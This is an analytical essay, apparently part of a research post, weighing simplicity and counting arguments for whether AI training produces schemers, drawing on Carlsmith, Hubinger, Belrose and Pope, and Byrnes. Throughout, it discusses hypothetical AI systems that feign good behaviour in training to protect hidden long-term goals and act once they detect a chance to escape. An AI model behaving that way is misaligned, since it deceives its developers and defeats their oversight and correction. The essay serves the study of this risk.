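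## Do arguments that training favours simple goals survive these distinctions?

The best-known dispute about simple goals concerns schemers, which behave well in training so they can pursue a different goal later. One argument for expecting schemers is that they can have simpler goals than other systems. Another is that there are more possible schemers. People often conflate these arguments, but they depend on different assumptions about what the phenotype is and how probable each phenotype is.

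### The simplicity argument

Carlsmith discusses a version of the simplicity argument that Hubinger gave in 2022. If a system knows it is in training and expects a bad score to change its goal, its best plan for now is to score well, whether it wants the world to be full of gold coins or hydrogen in a hundred years. Almost any long-term goal could therefore produce good behaviour in training. A system that isn't scheming in this way needs a more specific goal to behave well, such as the one its designers intended. Because so many goals motivate scheming, the simplest of them is probably simpler than the intended goal, and training that favours simple goals would favour it.

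The difference in simplicity depends on which goal the designers intended. "Act in accordance with human values" may be a complex goal, but "get gold coins in this episode" isn't. Hubinger and his co-authors have suggested elsewhere that minimising errors in predicting the next piece of text is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is partly why Hubinger is less worried about scheming in the first stage of training a language model, when the model learns to predict text.

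The argument can also use pointers to concepts in a world model that every system shares. Suppose the intended goal is the 12,634th entry in Carlsmith's imagined database, and some goals that motivate scheming are among the first 100. In binary, the intended goal's address takes 14 bits and the scheming goals' addresses take at most 7, so they are at least 7 bits shorter. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the argument, but he expects the difference to be tiny compared with the size of the network.

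### The counting argument

The counting argument doesn't depend on simplicity. A wide range of goals lead to scheming, while only a few specific goals make a system score well without it. Most of the possible systems that score well are therefore schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids them. He admits that this isn't especially principled.

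When people say that scheming goals are "simple", they sometimes mean only that training could easily produce one. Carlsmith compares this to a box of gas, where "the molecules are spread out evenly" is a much more likely description than "the molecules are all in one corner". The first description covers far more arrangements, but each of them need not be simpler than an arrangement in the corner. Similarly, schemers could be common as a group even if every scheming goal were more complex than the intended one.

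### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that by the same reasoning, neural networks should never generalise. Many more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, so a count of functions suggests that training should almost always find one that fails on new data.

Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. If every function that fits the training problems were equally likely, the network would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts. But networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

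Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. A forum post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is:

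- 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle;
- 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius;
- 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

The post argues that describing a complex system only by its goal distorts it, much as a flat map of the Earth can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The share of goals that lead to scheming may look large only because of how someone chose to list the goals.

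Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares these arguments with the creationist argument that evolution couldn't have found working proteins by chance because so few of the possible proteins work. The RNA studies show how such a count can mislead, since a small random sample of sequences contained nearly all the coarse shapes in a database of natural RNA. A molecule with the right shape may still not work, but counting sequences is a poor way to judge how hard a shape is to find.

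The overfitting example is a strong objection to giving every goal the same weight. Belrose and Pope think it also defeats the hazy version of the argument, since there are "lots of ways" to overfit too. In the comments on their post, Matthew Barnett agrees that this version is weak but says it still provides some evidence. Belrose replies that it is fine to call a negligible amount "no evidence".

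Tests on new data show that networks usually don't overfit badly, but a schemer would pass the same tests, because it behaves well whenever it thinks it is in training. So although the overfitting example shows that the counting argument isn't valid as it stands, networks' success on these tests doesn't show that schemers are rare. Belrose and Pope's estimate that scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less of emerging spontaneously therefore needs more support than the failure of the counting argument.

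### Counting parameter settings or programs

Hubinger replied in the comments that he had never meant to count functions and agreed that doing so is unsound. He counts parameter settings, or programs made of random bits. A simple function can then have a large share of the total because there are many ways to write it. For example, a program that needs only 100 of 1,000 bits accounts for 2^900 of the possible bit strings, because the other 900 bits can be anything, while one that needs 600 bits accounts for only 2^400. This count doesn't predict overfitting, because a short general rule for addition gets a larger share than a long list of answers.

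One of the post's authors answered that these versions are much weaker than a count of goals. The author said it is easy to see why there might be more scheming goals than non-scheming ones, but the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers is empirical and could easily be false. The author also objected that an idealised learner that considers all possible programs works very differently from gradient descent. Hubinger accepts that such a learner is a poor model of neural networks, but says one should use the closest model of deep learning that one can still reason about.

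I think both sides are partly right. Hubinger's count uses the right genotype, and the experiments comparing gradient descent with random sampling give some reason to count parameter settings. But nobody in this exchange has estimated how many settings produce a schemer, or explained how to tell from a network's parameters whether it is one.

A similar exchange took place in 2026 in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. A commenter argued that, of all the weight settings that would make a gigantic language model superintelligent, only a vanishingly small share would make it friendly. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution produces legs quite readily, because it selects for much more than intelligence.

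The DNA figures are a guess, but the example shows why a count over all intelligent systems isn't enough. Training also selects for particular behaviour, so the relevant count covers only the settings that produce it. But if schemers and non-schemers behave equally well in training, this selection may not separate them. The post treats counting arguments as some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers train real systems.

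### Two sides of one argument?

A reader who later reviewed Belrose and Pope's post asked what a counting argument adds if simple goals are already more likely. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. The reader also pointed out that in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to make agents go for it much more often, although a huge number of strange policies would also have fitted those levels.

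Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A list of possible goals ("aardvark", "abacus" and so on) is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness", but the instruction "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". A program that leaves the goal blank could use whatever random bits come next in memory as its goal. Leaving the goal open therefore makes the program shorter and allows more versions of it.

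We can see this by counting programs of 1,000 bits. Suppose a schemer needs 500 particular bits and can have any goal, while a helpful system needs those 500 bits plus another 50 to specify helpfulness. There are then 2^500 schemers and 2^450 helpful systems, so a random program is about 10^15 times as likely to be a schemer. The 50-bit difference in length gives the same ratio.

But suppose a schemer also needs 60 bits to work out when to behave well and when to pursue its own goal. It then needs 560 bits in total, compared with 550 for the helpful system, so helpful systems are about a thousand times as common. The result depends on whether the intended goal or the reasoning needed for scheming takes more bits, and neither number is known for a real network.

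Byrnes argues that powerful AI systems will already be able to plan and deceive, so we shouldn't count the complexity of those abilities against schemers. That would remove much of the 60 bits, but a system that can deceive people may still need something extra to make it deceive its developers in pursuit of its own goal. Byrnes also notes that deception takes more computation, because the system must track both the truth and its story. He thinks this counts against scheming, though perhaps only infinitesimally.

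His reply persuaded the reader to lower their rating of the post from +9 to +1. Even so, Byrnes says counting arguments would provide negligible evidence of danger if scheming weren't a realistic possibility for other reasons. He thinks scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and he isn't sure the concept is a good way to think about current language models.

### What each version assumes

The table compares these arguments with simplicity bias for functions, using the same terms for all of them.

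| Argument | Genotype | Phenotype | Probability distribution | Complexity measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias for functions | Parameter settings | Answers to a fixed set of inputs | Random parameters | Usually Lempel-Ziv | A link to goals |
| Counting functions | None | Answers to all inputs | Equal for every function that fits | None needed | Agreement with experiments |
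| Counting goals | None | Goal | Equal for every goal that scores well | None needed | A fixed list of goals and a reason for equal weights |
| Counting parameter settings | Parameter settings | Schemer or not | Random parameters that score well | None needed | A readout of the network's goal and an estimate of the numbers |
| Counting programs | Random bits | Schemer or not | Halves with every extra bit needed | Program length | A readout and a link to neural networks |
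| Simplicity of goals | Parameter settings | Stored goal | Higher for simpler goals | Length of code, number of parameters or length of pointer | A readout, one agreed measure and evidence of the bias |

Only the first row has all the measurements it needs, and it isn't about goals. The argument that counts parameter settings is the closest to the first row because it uses the same genotype and distribution. But its phenotype, "schemer or not", has only two possible values, so it doesn't meet the condition that there be many phenotypes. The bound on complex outputs therefore can't be used to determine which value is more likely. That would require directly estimating the share of parameter space that each value occupies.

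### From simple functions to simple goals

One reason Carlsmith gives for thinking that training selects for simplicity is evidence that random parameters tend to produce simple functions. He then asks whether such a preference would favour schemers, and compares the complexity of their goals with that of other systems' goals. The evidence is about functions, so applying it to goals requires another step.

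Hubinger's assumption of a shared world model and optimisation procedure provides part of that step. A policy is at most about as complex as its planner, world model and goal combined, so if the first two are the same, a goal that takes 20 fewer bits lowers this limit by 20 bits. But the simplicity argument requires simple goals to be probable, and the simplicity-bias bound implies only that complex functions are improbable.

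This gap doesn't arise for random programs, because the coding theorem also gives a lower limit on probability. That makes the argument look convincing for programs, but the lower limit isn't guaranteed for neural networks. We also can't conclude that a complex intended goal is improbable, since a complex goal can lead to simple behaviour, as it did in the corridor.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. In their parody, training should prefer overfitting because an overfitted network could give the same answer to every problem outside the training set, which is very simple. This is mistaken because it measures only the function's behaviour outside the training set. In the addition example, describing a network that adds correctly on 992 randomly chosen problems and answers zero everywhere else requires specifying those problems, which takes about 18,000 bits. A program that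 adds all numbers correctly is short.

The simplicity argument about schemers could have the same problem if it compares only goals and leaves out what a schemer needs to tell training from a chance to act. But a schemer could use its general knowledge to tell them apart and wouldn't need a list of training examples, so the added complexity could be much smaller than in the parody.

Belrose and Pope also argue that what we know about neural networks is evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This argument has the advantage of relying on a bias in behaviour, which researchers can measure. However, networks can learn to respond to small differences when doing so helps them in training. A system that has learned to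 do this for other tasks might need to learn little more to do it when scheming.

A preference for simple functions helps networks learn because many patterns in the world are simple. In addition, for example, a simple rule gives the correct answers. Extending the bias to goals also requires care because, as Carlsmith points out, there are no "true goals" for a network to discover, except on some views on which there are moral facts. He compares a network that prefers simple goals to a person who doesn't believe in moral facts but still prefers a simple morality because simple theories tend to be true elsewhere.

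This removes one explanation for a preference for simple goals, but others remain. For example, a simpler goal might leave more parameters free for other tasks. Untrained networks with random parameters also tend to compute simple functions, so that bias doesn't depend on there being a correct answer. It could therefore extend to goals, but someone would have to show that it does.

### Would a schemer want hydrogen?

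Carlsmith suggests testing the simplicity argument by what it predicts about schemers' goals. If training selects very strongly for simple goals, and we can ignore the order in which a network learns things, we should expect schemers to have some of the simplest long-term goals possible. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest, training might produce a system with that goal even if all its training was about gold coins and hydrogen never mattered.

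He is sceptical of this prediction. In most stories about schemers, the goal has some connection to training, such as wanting gold things for all time. A defender of the simplicity argument could reply that concepts used often in training become easier to turn into goals. But this would also make the intended goal and the reward easier to adopt, since both are especially important in training.

The experiments on games fit this scepticism to some extent, because the agents went for corners, dishes, keys and coloured objects that had been useful in training, rather than for something unrelated. But the experiments are only a weak test. An agent that doesn't scheme needs a goal that helps it score well, while the prediction about hydrogen is about agents that would score well whatever their goal was.

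Strong selection for simplicity also weakens the schemer's reason for behaving well, which is to stop training from changing its goal. If training will keep replacing that goal with a simpler one anyway, good behaviour won't protect it. Hubinger suggests that the system might still behave well in case its goal is the one training favours most. Carlsmith replies that this gives the system no reason to behave well if it can tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

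In his response to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith notes that neither the counting argument nor the simplicity argument depends on the path that training takes, and that his report discusses two arguments that do. In one, a system learns a long-term goal connected to its tasks and only later realises that scheming would help it achieve that goal. In the other, training changes an imperfect goal until the system scores well, and the nearest goal that works happens to motivate scheming. Neither of these arguments requires the final goal to be especially simple. To test them, researchers would have to track how an agent's goals change during training, as well as compare the goals it could have ended up with.
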